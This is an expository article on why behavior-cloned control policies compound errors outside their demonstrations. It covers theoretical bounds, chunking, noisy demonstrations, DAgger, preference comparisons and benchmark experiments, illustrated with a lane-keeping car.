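# Why policies trained only by imitation fail on unfamiliar states, and how preference comparisons can correct them

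## Imitation, preference comparisons and the claim to be tested

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone who does it well. Engineers use it when the right behavior is easier to demonstrate than to write down as rules or score with numbers. Steering a car was one of its first uses. Its best-known weakness is that a program trained only on good examples has no example to follow after its first mistake. One proposed remedy is to let the copied behavior vary within limits and have a person judge which of two attempts was better.

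Lane keeping illustrates both the weakness of training only by imitation and how preference comparisons can correct it. Suppose a company records careful highway drivers, none of whom leaves the lane, and trains a program to steer as they did. The recordings contain many small corrections near the middle of the lane but no example of how to get back in from the shoulder.

### What the program learns from the drivers

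The car's state at each moment consists of its position in the lane, its heading, its speed and the road ahead. The program receives a camera image of that state and returns an action, here a steering angle. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the program takes action a in state s. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one drive, and the horizon H is the number of steps in it. For example, a program that steers ten times a second has a horizon of 600 in a one-minute drive. A demonstration is an expert's trajectory, with no score attached.

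Behavioral cloning turns n such demonstrations into an ordinary prediction problem. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the log-loss form:

$$\pi^{BC} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,\,h} -\ln \pi(a_{i,h} \mid s_{i,h})$$

Here s and a are the state and the driver's action at step h of demonstration i, and the sum covers every step of all n demonstrations. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If the policy gives the driver's action a probability of 0.9, the loss at that step is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11; if it gives 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. For a continuous steering angle, engineers often minimize the squared error instead, which is equivalent if the policy is a normal distribution of fixed width centered on its predicted angle.

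Every term in that sum belongs to a state that some driver visited. Two policies that steer identically inside the lane therefore have equal losses, even if policy A turns back when outside it and policy B holds straight on. More recordings of the same kind would not separate them, and which one training produces depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. The demonstration support is the set of states and actions that the recordings cover, so the shoulder is off-support. Some authors loosely call this set the demonstration manifold.

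The car can reach unfamiliar states without any dramatic failure. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists ordinary causes of a first deviation, including a network too small to reproduce the expert, too few recordings, noisy sensors and delayed controls. At 25 meters per second, a steady heading error of one degree carries a car about 0.44 meters sideways every second. In a lane 3.5 meters wide, a car 1.8 meters wide has 0.85 meters to spare on each side, so it touches the line in about two seconds. Well before then, the camera images no longer resemble the recorded ones. This difference between the states in training and in use is called covariate shift. The policy steers worse in unfamiliar states, which leads the car into even less familiar ones, so the errors compound. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) attributes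 the problem to the fact that cloning gives the policy no means of returning to the demonstrated states.

Pomerleau encountered this problem around 1990 with ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a converted van from about five minutes of human driving. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he pointed out that a person who keeps to the middle of the road never supplies images from which the network would have to recover. He therefore shifted and rotated each camera image by up to 1.25 meters and 6 degrees to make 14 more, and computed the steering that would bring the van back in each case. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) used a similar method at NVIDIA in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They trained only on stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, and warned that without examples of recovery the car would slowly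 drift off the road. Neither paper reports a run without the altered images, so the need for them rests on the engineers' judgment.

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, and tested it in 433 simulated scenes reconstructed from real roads. After fine-tuning on human driving logs alone, the model scored zero in 91 scenes, including 56 where the car left the road or its route and 15 where it hit something in front. They then let the model drive in simulation, collected the states it reached, and trained it on a path back wherever they could compute one. The number of zero scores fell to about 35. Departures from the road or route fell to 16, while front collisions stayed at 15, as one would expect from corrections that covered steering but not braking. When they removed the recovery paths from training, performance fell nearly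 to that of the logs-only model. They chose their training recipe using the same 433 scenes, so these results probably overstate the improvement.

All of these fixes need a person or program that can give the correct action in the bad state. Pomerleau could calculate that action using geometry. Gao and colleagues used a teacher program with access to the map, but even that program gave no target once the car was more than 5 meters or 60 degrees off its reference path. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) generalizes the idea: the policy acts, an expert labels each state the policy reached with the right action, and training starts again on the enlarged dataset. Zare and colleagues note that frequent requests tire the expert and that the labels arrive late or wrong. Macuglia and colleagues consider a constantly available expert often impractical, and replace the expert with preference comparisons.

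### Asking which of two clips is better

In a preference query, a judge watches two clips and says which is better. Suppose both clips begin with the car half a meter over the line. In clip 1 it eases back into the lane, and in clip 2 it drifts onto the shoulder. A passenger can answer at once, even if they could not name the right steering angle ten times a second. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses the same starting point for both clips in every query, which makes them comparable.

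The usual mathematical account of such answers is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each clip has a hidden utility u, and that the judge prefers clip 1 with a probability given by the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_1 - u_2)}}$$

When two clips have equal utilities, the judge is equally likely to choose either. The probability of choosing the clip with higher utility is 0.73 for a gap of 1, 0.88 for a gap of 2 and 0.98 for a gap of 4. It depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both utilities doesn't change it. The model allows only for random mistakes that become rarer as the gap grows. A judge who consistently prefers the gentle drift onto the shoulder because they dislike sharp steering is not making a random mistake, and the fitted utilities would reproduce that preference.

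Nobody observes the utilities, so they have to come from the answers. The function that estimates them is the reward model. Macuglia and colleagues take it to be linear: a list of numerical features φ describes each trajectory, and the utility is their weighted sum, w · φ. Suppose the only feature is the average distance beyond the line, 0.2 meters in clip 1 and 1.2 meters in clip 2. With a weight of −2 per meter the utilities are −0.4 and −2.4, and the gap of 2 gives the 0.88 above. To find the weight, one minimizes the cross-entropy between the predicted probabilities p and the answers o (1 if the judge chose clip 1, otherwise 0), plus a penalty on large weights:

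$$L(w) = -\sum_k \left[ o_k \ln p_k + (1 - o_k) \ln(1 - p_k) \right] + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2$$

With a weight of zero, the predicted probability is 0.5 for every pair, and the loss on the judge's choice of clip 1 is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 at a weight of −2 and 0.02 at −4. The penalty is needed because training on this one answer without it would push the weight towards minus infinity. Any negative weight scores policy A above policy B, which breaks the tie left by the demonstrations.

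*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) states that each comparison provides one bit of information, however long the clips are. The judge also doesn't indicate which part of the worse clip was bad. Researchers therefore try to choose informative queries. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), the learner keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and picks each new query based on the earlier answers. If all the plausible reward functions agree on which clip in a pair is better, asking about that pair won't help the learner distinguish between them.

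In online reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. For the car, an engineer might give +1 for each step inside the lane and −100 for leaving the road. Someone has to choose these numbers, which is hard for tasks less clearly defined than lane keeping. The policy also learns about the −100 penalty only by leaving the road, or by coming close enough to generalize. Starting from random steering, it would leave the road many times before it learned to stay on. Santana notes that this kind of trial and error can be risky on physical systems.

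Preference comparisons can replace a hand-written reward, but they can't provide information about a state outside the demonstrations until a real or simulated trajectory has reached it. Clip 2, for example, can show a car drifting onto the shoulder only because some trajectory took it there. Simulation makes the drift harmless, but it does the same for reinforcement learning. Comparisons are therefore safer than reinforcement learning only if they require fewer such trajectories, or less dangerous ones.

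### Two kinds of blind spot

A blind spot is a set of states in which the policy acts badly but neither its training error nor its own confidence indicates a problem. Blind spots can arise in two quite different ways.

The shoulder is an uncovered state because no driver went there. Its camera image clearly differs from one taken in the lane, however, so a policy could in principle respond to it correctly. Pomerleau found a less obvious case when he trained ALVINN on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network learned to drive the road well, but in the opposite direction it swerved from side to side because it had come to rely on the ditch, which was now on the left. The original training data could not have exposed this reliance, but recordings of the return trip would presumably have corrected it. More data, including comparisons, can fill a gap in coverage if someone collects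 them from the missing states.

In the other case, two situations look identical to the policy but call for different actions. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. Its inputs do not distinguish an ambulance from other vehicles, so it confidently drives on when it should pull over.

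Suppose that 99 out of 100 such encounters involve an ordinary van and one involves an ambulance, and that each time a judge compares a clip of driving on with a clip of pulling over. If the reward model has only the policy's inputs, it cannot distinguish the two situations, so it is fitted to 99 answers for driving on and one for pulling over, as if all 100 were about the same pair of clips. The best fit is a utility gap of ln 99, about 4.6, in favor of driving on. A thousand more answers in the same proportion would not change the gap. The seriousness of the rare case doesn't help much either, because each answer counts once, however emphatic it is. A reward model with richer inputs, such as the judge's view of the flashing lights, could score the two situations differently, but the policy would still have to respond to both in the same way because it receives the same image.

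Comparisons may still help here, because answers that stay split on apparently identical clips suggest that an input is missing. An engineer can then add a sensor or have the car ask for help. If the missing fact was visible a moment earlier, giving the policy recent images as well as the current one may be enough.

### The claim

Macuglia and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, state the case for the combined method in its strong form. Their related-work section describes imitation-only methods as lacking robustness outside the demonstration manifold. It then credits the paper's experiments with showing that exploration guided by preference comparisons "corrects for blind spots with far fewer risky interactions than pure online RL". That sentence contains several claims, and some could hold while others fail:

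1. Policies trained only by imitation fail in states outside the demonstration support.
2. Preference comparisons carry usable information about what to do in those states.
3. Targeted queries find the regions where the policy acts badly.
4. The whole procedure costs fewer risky interactions than online reinforcement learning.

The lane-keeping example makes the failure of imitation plausible, but the equal losses of policies A and B show only that training does not rule it out. A network may still extrapolate well, and we need proofs and experiments to find out how often it does. Whether comparisons are usable depends on both the judge and the features. If φ leaves out the distance beyond the line, clips 1 and 2 may have the same feature values, and then no weight can give them different rewards.

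The bad regions are hard to find. Query-selection methods, including the one in BRIDGE, the algorithm that Macuglia and colleagues propose, look for pairs about which the learner's estimates are uncertain. By definition, a blind spot can't be detected from the policy's own confidence. Uncertainty about the reward is a different quantity, so a search guided by it may still find the shoulder, but the definitions don't guarantee that it will.

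The last claim is about the number of risky interactions, so testing it requires defining one. A risky interaction could be a step over the line, a drive that ends in a collision, or any real-world trial of an untested policy. Macuglia and colleagues don't report any of these. Their experiments measure regret, the value lost compared with always using the best policy, and the online method they compare against also learns from preferences rather than from a hand-written reward. A policy's regret may not reflect how dangerous it is. A car that drives at half speed on an empty road loses a good deal of value but endangers nobody, while one that cuts across the shoulder once in a thousand drives may lose almost none.

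## What proofs say about imitation outside its demonstrations

The lane-keeping example doesn't show how often a cloned policy strays outside its demonstrations, or how much it loses when it does. Theorists have put bounds on both. The loss they derive ranges from one that hardly changes with the length of the episode to one that doubles with every step, depending on what they assume about the policy, the actions and the environment.

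### How one mistake can cost the rest of the episode

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the standard analysis in 2010. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so an episode of H steps earns at most H. J(π) is the average total reward of a policy π, and the superscripts E and BC mark the expert and the cloned policy. The expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state. In the states the expert reaches at step h, the clone chooses a different action with probability εₕ, and ε is the average of εₕ over the episode. An engineer can estimate ε from demonstrations held out of training.

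Let the expert and the clone start in the same state and meet the same random events. Until they first disagree they follow the same path, so the probability that their first disagreement comes at step h is at most εₕ. After that, the clone may be in a state that no demonstration covers. The analysis assumes the worst there, namely that the clone earns nothing on that step or any later one, which costs at most H − h + 1. Summing over the steps at which the first disagreement could come gives

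$$J(\pi^{E}) - J(\pi^{BC}) \le \sum_{h=1}^{H} \varepsilon_h (H - h + 1) \le H \sum_{h=1}^{H} \varepsilon_h = \varepsilon H^2$$

One factor of H counts the chances to make a mistake, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil.

If mistakes are unrecoverable, a clone with an error rate of 0.01 at every step loses the reward from about 37 steps, on average, over a horizon of 100. It gets its reward at step h only if it has made no mistake so far, which has a probability of 0.99^h, so the average loss is the sum of 1 − 0.99^h over the 100 steps. If each mistake loses only the reward for the step on which it happens, the average loss is 100 × 0.01, or 1 step. The quadratic growth is easier to see at an error rate of 0.001, where the average loss from unrecoverable mistakes is 4.9 steps out of 100 and 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss.

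Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that Ross and Bagnell found a three-state environment in which the loss does grow this way, so ε alone cannot give a better bound. The bound is still only an upper limit on the loss. Policies A and B from the lane-keeping example have the same ε because they steer identically inside the lane, but when they stray, A loses a few steps and B loses the rest of the drive.

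### Labels for the states the learner reaches

DAgger, which Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, gets around this because its expert labels come from states that the learner itself reaches, such as the shoulder. How much these labels help depends on whether the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Let Qₕ(s, a) be the average reward from step h onward if the policy takes action a in state s and the expert takes over for every later step. The recoverability parameter is the most that one wrong action can cost under those terms:

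$$\mu = \max_{s,\,a,\,h} \left[ Q_h(s, \pi^{E}(s)) - Q_h(s, a) \right]$$

If an expert driver could recover from any single wrong steering command while losing no more than ten steps' reward, μ is at most 10, but it can be as large as H if one wrong command can send the car over a cliff.

The factor μ enters the bound through a comparison of policies in which the learner acts for the first h steps and the expert for the rest. Raising h by one gives the learner one more action, which adds at most μ to the loss if the two disagree in the state reached, and nothing if they agree. Going from h = 0 (the expert alone) to h = H (the learner alone) therefore adds at most μHε′, where ε′ is the rate of disagreement in the states that the learner itself reaches. With an ε′ of 0.01 and a horizon of 100, the bound is 1 step for a μ of 1, 10 steps for a μ of 10, and no better than the quadratic bound for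 a μ of 100.

DAgger's labels serve to make ε′ small. Let Π be the set of candidate policies among which the learner chooses, |Π| their number, and n the number of training episodes. Up to constants, Foster and colleagues give DAgger's guarantee as

$$J(\pi^{E}) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \mu H \, \frac{\log |\Pi|}{n}$$

Demonstrations alone can achieve something similar if they are varied enough. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) consider an expert who visits every state that the learner visits, though perhaps less often. If no state is more than C times as common for the learner as for the expert, an error rate of ε on the expert's states becomes at most Cε on the learner's, and the loss is at most CμεH. With a C of 5 and a μ of 1, the bound in the earlier example is 5 steps. But C is infinite if the learner reaches even one state that the expert never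 visits, such as the shoulder of the road when the demonstrations come from careful drivers who never leave the lane.

### Counting mistakes by the episode

Policies with the same error rate of 0.01 per step can behave very differently. One might make a single mistake in every 100-step episode, while another gets 99 episodes exactly right and every action wrong in the hundredth. Even if its mistakes are unrecoverable, the second policy loses at most 1 step per episode on average, because they all occur in the same episode. The first can lose far more, but almost any demonstration would be enough to reveal its mistakes.

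Foster and colleagues built their 2024 result on this observation. Let p be the probability that an expert episode contains at least one state in which the clone would act differently, and let R be the largest total reward an episode can have. The clone matches the expert exactly in the remaining episodes, so it loses at most pR on average. A candidate policy with a given p reproduces all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). With |Π| candidates, the chance that at least one this bad reproduces them all is at most |Π|e^(−pn), which becomes small once p is somewhat above log|Π|/n. The loss is therefore on the order of R log|Π|/n. If each step earns up to 1, R equals the horizon H, and the loss grows linearly with H instead of quadratically.

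The policy that loses 37 steps shows how this fits with the older analysis. Its p is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, so it would reproduce ten demonstrations without error only about once in 23,000 attempts. A learner that could represent the expert would therefore discard it almost immediately.

This short argument covers candidates that never randomize. To include those that do, Foster and colleagues train with the logarithmic loss, which is the cloning formula given earlier, and compare the probabilities that two policies assign to whole episodes. For a deterministic expert they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

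$$J(\pi^{E}) - J(\pi^{BC}) \le 8R \, \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The proof avoids covariate shift by using the fact that the expert and the clone follow the same path until they first disagree. An episode run by the clone is therefore exactly as likely to contain at least one disagreement as an episode run by the expert, so the clone's errors on the expert's episodes are enough to bound how often it goes wrong on its own.

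The number of candidates can bring the second factor of H back. If one policy serves every step, as in most neural networks, log|Π| does not depend on the horizon. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, log|Π| is itself proportional to H. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the guarantees then compare as follows, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic terms:

| Method | One policy for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
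|---|---|---|
| Log-loss cloning | H log\|Π\| / n | H² log\|Πₕ\| / n |
| DAgger | μH log\|Π\| / n | μH log\|Πₕ\| / n |

Here Πₕ is the set of candidates for a single step. DAgger has a clear advantage only in the right-hand column, and only when μ is well below H. In the left-hand column, Foster and colleagues prove that no method can beat a loss proportional to H/n on every problem, even if the expert labels every state the learner visits and any single mistake adds only one step's worth of loss.

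To see why, suppose one drive in n takes place entirely in fog, which calls for different behavior. In n training drives, the learner has about a 37% chance of meeting no fog, in which case even an expert in the passenger seat has no foggy states to label. If the learner then guesses wrong about how to drive in fog, it loses a little on every step of every foggy drive.

The guarantee is weaker for human demonstrators, who don't act identically each time. When the expert's choices are random, Foster and colleagues obtain a loss on the order of H√(log|Π|/n), and they prove that neither offline nor online methods can improve on it in general. At a horizon of 100, reducing the loss to one step then takes on the order of 10,000 × log|Π| demonstrations, compared with 100 × log|Π| for a deterministic expert. The learner needs fewer demonstrations if the expert's random choices make little difference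 to the outcome.

The theorem also assumes that Π contains the expert. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that receives its own previous action as an input. Because drivers who are braking usually keep braking, the car learns to repeat its previous action, so it continues to brake after one mistaken touch of the brakes. They attribute such failures to too little data or to a set of candidates that lacks the expert. If the set lacks the expert, every candidate keeps some error rate no matter how many demonstrations there are, and a clone whose error rate stays at 0.01 per step can keep losing its 37 steps. They conclude that if there are also states the expert never visits, the quadratic loss is unavoidable in the worst case unless the learner can keep consulting the expert.

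Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees nothing about how the policy behaves outside the demonstrations. It treats the entire value of an episode as lost at the first mistake and limits only how often that happens. It also assumes that the car starts in the same range of states, and under the same conditions, as the recorded drivers did, so it doesn't cover a car that starts on the shoulder.

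### Continuous actions and nearly correct copies

If a network outputs a steering angle of 2.31 degrees where the driver chose 2.30, it counts as disagreeing with the driver. With continuous actions, p is therefore close to 1, and the loss bound of pR is uninformative. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with functions whose slope never exceeds 1. A learner can estimate such a function to within about 1/n from n exact samples, but in the worst case it almost never predicts the exact value at a new point. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact agreement possible, though the rounding errors may grow during the episode.

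For continuous control, then, the useful measure of error is the distance between the clone's action and the expert's, and the main concern is whether small differences stay small. In a stable system, the effect of any nudge dies away exponentially, so one might expect them to. If a nudge shrinks by a tenth at each step, only 12% of it remains after 20 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues assume this kind of stability both when nobody controls the system and when the expert does. The learner does not know the system's dynamics.

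Even so, they prove that the loss can grow exponentially with H for what they call simple policies, in which the average action varies smoothly with the state and any random noise has the same distribution in every state. The fixed-width normal distribution mentioned earlier for steering angles is simple if its center varies smoothly. They construct a family of systems in which a learner can reach a small error ε on the expert's states. But for every learning method that returns simple policies, some system in the family produces a loss of at least a constant times 1.05^H × ε, up to a ceiling. 1.05^H is 2.7 at 20 steps, 131 at 100 and more than 17,000 at 200. The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning with known rewards, because it depends on the form of the policy and not on how the learner found it.

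The core of the proof is a pair of systems that the demonstrations cannot distinguish. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and the action adds u to the first and v to the second. With one choice of the free parameter in their construction, the next values x′ and y′ are

$$\text{System 1:}\quad x' = 1.4x + 0.6y + u, \qquad y' = -0.6x + 0.2y + v$$

$$\text{System 2:}\quad x' = -0.9x + 0.6y + u, \qquad y' = 0.2y + v$$

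The expert in system 1 plays u = −1.4x − 0.6y and v = 0.6x. The expert in system 2 plays u = 0.9x − 0.6y and v = 0. Both bring x to zero in one step. Every demonstration in this part of the state space has x = 0, so both experts play u = −0.6y and v = 0. The recordings from the two systems are therefore identical, and they show how to respond to y but not to x.

A smooth policy is nearly linear close to the origin, so a single number a describes how its u responds to a small x. If the policy also copies the expert's response to y, the next x is (1.4 + a)x in system 1 and (−0.9 + a)x in system 2. Setting a to −1.4 eliminates the error in system 1 but multiplies its size by 2.3 at each step in system 2. The best compromise, −0.25, multiplies the error's size by 1.15 per step in both systems, so it grows about 16-fold in 20 steps and more than 1,000-fold in 50.

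Doing nothing would have been safe in either system. In system 1, for example, a positive x pushes y down, and y then pulls x back. The learner cancels that pull by copying the expert's −0.6y. The initial error in x comes from a different region of the state space, where the expert follows a curved function that the learner can only approximate.

The learner lacks a single bit of information, which it could get by observing one step with x away from zero. Simchowitz and colleagues show several policies that can still remove the error in a one-variable version, x′ = ±1.2x + u, where the learner doesn't know the sign. A policy that alternates between −1.2x and +1.2x cancels the error within two steps. So does one that remembers the last step and infers the sign from it. A policy that picks one of these two actions by coin toss at each step has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of still having an error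 after ten steps, but in that case the error has grown more than 6,000-fold. A deterministic policy without memory can also succeed if it switches sign between successive bands of x, but such a policy isn't smooth.

These policies are tailored to the example, and a weaker lower bound still applies to a broad class of smooth policies whose randomness depends on the state. Better data can avoid the problem more generally. If the expert's states spread smoothly over a region instead of lying on a thin line, and the expert stabilizes the system, then a smooth clone's loss is at most proportional to H times its training error, plus a small term for states near the edge of the region.

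Systems that are unstable without control are harder. For these, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to 2^H × ε, again up to a ceiling. With ordinary demonstrations, the bound holds for every learning method and every kind of policy, including those with memory or state-dependent randomness. Their proof requires the number of state variables to grow with the logarithm of H, and a horizon of 20 requires at least 30 variables. The guarantee for well-spread data still applies if the demonstrations meet its conditions, because it does not require the uncontrolled system to be stable.

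### Acting in chunks and adding noise to demonstrations

Robot engineers often use action chunking, in which the policy predicts its next k actions from one observation and executes them all before taking another. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how this affects compounding error. The analysis assumes that a small change in the state or action changes the next state by at most the same amount, and that a policy's action changes by no more than the state does.

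Suppose the learner's state is off by e. A policy that observes the state at every step carries that error forward and adds an action error of up to e + ε, so the next state is off by up to 2e + ε. The error can therefore double at every step and grow by a factor of 2^H over H steps. A policy that acts in chunks of length k chooses all k actions based on the state at the start of the chunk. Each action adds an error of up to e + ε, so by the end of the chunk the state is off by up to (k + 1)e + kε. Over H/k chunks, the error can grow by a factor of (k + 1)^(H/k).

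For a horizon of 20, the factor is 2^20, or about 1.05 million, without chunking. With chunks of 5 it is 6^4, or 1,296, and with chunks of 10 it is 121. But ε now has to cover the whole chunk, and actions further ahead may be harder to predict.

Lazzati and colleagues prove the same upper bound for a policy that recomputes its action at every step but uses an observation k steps old. The benefit therefore comes from relying on an earlier state, which has accumulated less error, rather than from making fewer decisions. Their exponential lower bound is narrower than that of Simchowitz and colleagues. They prove only that a policy with small training error can fail this badly in some environment, not that every learner would end up with such a policy. Many robots avoid the exponential case because their actions are target positions that they reach almost immediately. The factors are then on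 the order of H² and H²/k, or 400 and 80 in the same example.

In stable systems, chunking can remove the horizon factor. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that the learner's deviation from the expert is then at most a constant times its training error, however long the episode. They require the system to be stable without control, the chunks to be long enough, and each chunk to be a plan that would stabilize some simulated version of the system. The policy must also execute the whole chunk, because the earlier lower bound still applies if it predicts several actions and executes only the first.

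Chunks can be fairly short because errors shrink while the policy isn't reacting to them. As a rough illustration, suppose a bad reaction by the policy multiplies an error by 5, and the system then shrinks it by a fifth at each step. After eight steps, the error is smaller than when the chunk began. If the reaction multiplied it by 50, this would take 18 steps. In a system that is unstable without control, errors grow during a chunk instead, and Zhang and colleagues warn against chunking there.

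For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues change how demonstrations are collected. While the expert acts, the engineer adds a small random disturbance to each executed action but records the action the expert intended. The recordings therefore include the expert's corrections of the resulting deviations. They prove that if half the demonstrations have noise and half do not, the learner's deviation is at most proportional to H times its training error, provided that the expert stabilizes the system and the policies and dynamics are smooth. Using only noisy demonstrations leaves an error that more data cannot remove, because the recordings no longer show exactly what happens on the undisturbed path.

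Random noise is enough because it enters the system through the actions, as the learner's errors do. Where small action errors grow fastest, the noise also pushes the expert furthest off course, so the recordings contain the largest corrections there. In the two-system example, noise in u would move x away from zero and immediately show which expert was acting. Unlike DAgger, the method gathers all its data before training and never runs an unfinished policy. But it requires disturbing a working system on purpose, which Zhang and colleagues concede may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots.

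### Conditions that decide the outcome

Some proofs show that each learning method does badly on at least one system, often one built for the proof. Others rule out failure by showing that the learner stays close to the expert's path or seldom leaves it. None of these theorems guarantees sensible behavior in a state far from every demonstration.

| Actions | Further conditions | Result | Growth of the loss with H |
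|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Deterministic expert among the candidates, one policy for all steps | Failure ruled out with enough data | Linear |
| Discrete | Expert not among the candidates, some states never demonstrated | Failure proved in the worst case | Quadratic |
| Continuous | Stable system, simple policy | Failure proved in the worst case | At least 1.05^H, up to a ceiling |
| Continuous | Stable system, sufficiently long executed chunks | Failure ruled out at low training error | None |
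| Continuous | Unstable system, ordinary demonstrations | Failure proved in the worst case for every method | At least 2^H, up to a ceiling |
| Continuous | Expert stabilizes the system, smooth policy, well-spread or partly noisy demonstrations | Failure ruled out at low training error | Linear |

The lane-keeping car has continuous actions, so the guarantees in the first two rows don't apply. The chunking guarantee doesn't either, because it requires a system that is stable without control, and a car with a small heading error and the wheel held straight keeps moving toward the edge of the lane. The last row could apply if the company slightly disturbed the steering while its drivers drove and recorded their corrections. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served much the same purpose. The recorded corrections would cover small departures from the drivers' usual path, but a car already half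 a meter over the line would still be outside the guarantee.

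## What experiments show about imitation outside its demonstrations

The worst cases in the proofs come from systems designed to be difficult, so they are a poor guide to how a cloned policy behaves on an ordinary task. Foster et al. and Simchowitz et al. both ran experiments alongside their theorems, and the results seem to conflict. The cloned policies in Foster et al. did about as well in 500-step episodes as in 50-step ones, while the errors of those in Simchowitz et al. grew rapidly within 32 steps.

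### Long episodes on ordinary and constructed systems

Foster and colleagues varied the length of each task and trained a new clone at each length. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure earns reward for walking to the right without falling. Its policy takes as input 17 numbers that describe the body and outputs six that drive the joints. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, the policy takes the screen image as input and outputs one of nine actions. Both experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Each clone started from random weights but had the same architecture as its expert, so it could in principle copy the expert exactly.

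Foster and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that the expert's total averaged 1 at every horizon H. As H rose from 50 to 500 steps, the gap in reward between expert and clone hardly changed on Walker2d and shrank a little on BeamRider. A constant gap means that the clone lost the same share of the expert's reward in long episodes as in short ones. In unscaled rewards, that loss would grow in proportion to H, much more slowly than the quadratic growth in the older bound. Foster and colleagues suspect that longer episodes can help because n demonstrations of H steps contain nH examples to learn from.

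In two other tasks, the gap grew with the horizon. In one, a car moves forward through a grid of lanes and must steer around obstacles. A crash ends its chance of any reward, so this is a fair test of unrecoverable mistakes, yet the gap grew only slightly. In the other, a small language model has to close a string of open brackets in the right order, and the gap clearly grew. Foster and colleagues attribute the growth in both cases to the expert becoming harder to copy as the task gets longer. As evidence, they point out that the expert networks' weights grew with the horizon, much more for the brackets than for the car. The weights are an indirect measure of difficulty, and their growth doesn't rule out some compounding.

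Simchowitz and colleagues built a four-variable version of the stable system from their proof. The expert always keeps the first variable at zero, so they measured how far it moved from zero under each cloned policy. They trained each policy on 8,192 demonstrations and ran it from 80 starting states. With ordinary squared-loss cloning, the deviation grew rapidly over the episode. It also grew during training, while the policy's error on held-out expert data was falling. Random actions caused larger deviations at first, but over longer runs they caused smaller deviations than every learned policy because the system damps disturbances on its own.

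A diffusion policy, which produces an action by refining random noise in several steps, strayed less than the ordinary clone. Executing actions in chunks of four or eight reduced the deviation further, and with chunking it did not grow exponentially.

The conflict may be explained by a difference in what the demonstrations contain. In the constructed system, no recording shows how to bring the first variable back to zero. A walking figure passes through many body positions and keeps regaining its balance, so its recordings probably contain many corrections, although neither team measured this. The squared loss doesn't explain the conflict, since Foster's Walker2d clones did about equally well with squared and logarithmic loss. Continuous actions don't explain it either, because Walker2d also has them, and neither does the choice of network, because both teams gave the clone one similar to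 the expert's.

The two teams also measured different things. A walker that moves differently from the expert can still earn full reward as long as it keeps walking, whereas Simchowitz and colleagues counted any deviation as an error. Their clone could therefore score badly for behavior that would lose little reward on Walker2d. The two sets of experiments suggest that errors need not compound on ordinary tasks, but that thousands of demonstrations may not prevent compounding if none of them contains the necessary correction.

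### Low error on recordings, poor driving

Engineers usually judge a clone by its error on held-out demonstrations, but the constructed system shows that this measure can be misleading. Spencer and colleagues describe a simpler example, a car that learns to repeat its previous action. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second and switches between accelerator and brake six times in a minute. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong on only 6 of the 600 recorded steps, or 1%. On the road, however, the previous action is the policy's own rather than the recorded driver's, so a car that starts with the brake on never moves.

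Researchers had reported this behavior for years, first with steering and later with braking. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called it causal misidentification, meaning that the cloned policy relies on something that merely accompanies the expert's action instead of what causes it. A telltale sign, they noted, is that giving the policy more information makes it perform worse once conditions change. They proposed a method that uses interventions to find the true causes. According to Spencer and colleagues, this method needs an expert's help during learning, much as DAgger does, though possibly less of it.

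Spencer and colleagues dispute the diagnosis. In the 2019 experiments the policy could observe all the relevant variables, so they argue that unlimited demonstrations covering every situation would have led cloning to the right policy. On their account, the failure is ordinary covariate shift, which more data or a more suitable network could fix. They accept that cloning can fail even with unlimited data if the driver reacts to something the policy can't observe, as with the ambulance in the earlier example.

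They also found that common benchmarks hardly expose the problem. With 25 demonstrations per task, their clones matched or nearly matched the expert on most of the simulated control tasks. On Walker2d the clone averaged 5,349 and the expert 5,496. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the clone was slightly ahead, at 4,605 to 4,487. The main exception was Ant, a four-legged walker, where the clone scored 3,353 and the expert 4,186, with large variation in both. When they repeated experiments in which other researchers had reported weak cloning, they got reasonable results by optimizing better and using different networks. They conclude that these benchmarks are too easy, because a well-trained clone copies the expert so closely that there is almost no error to compound. This also limits what we can conclude from Foster's Walker2d result.

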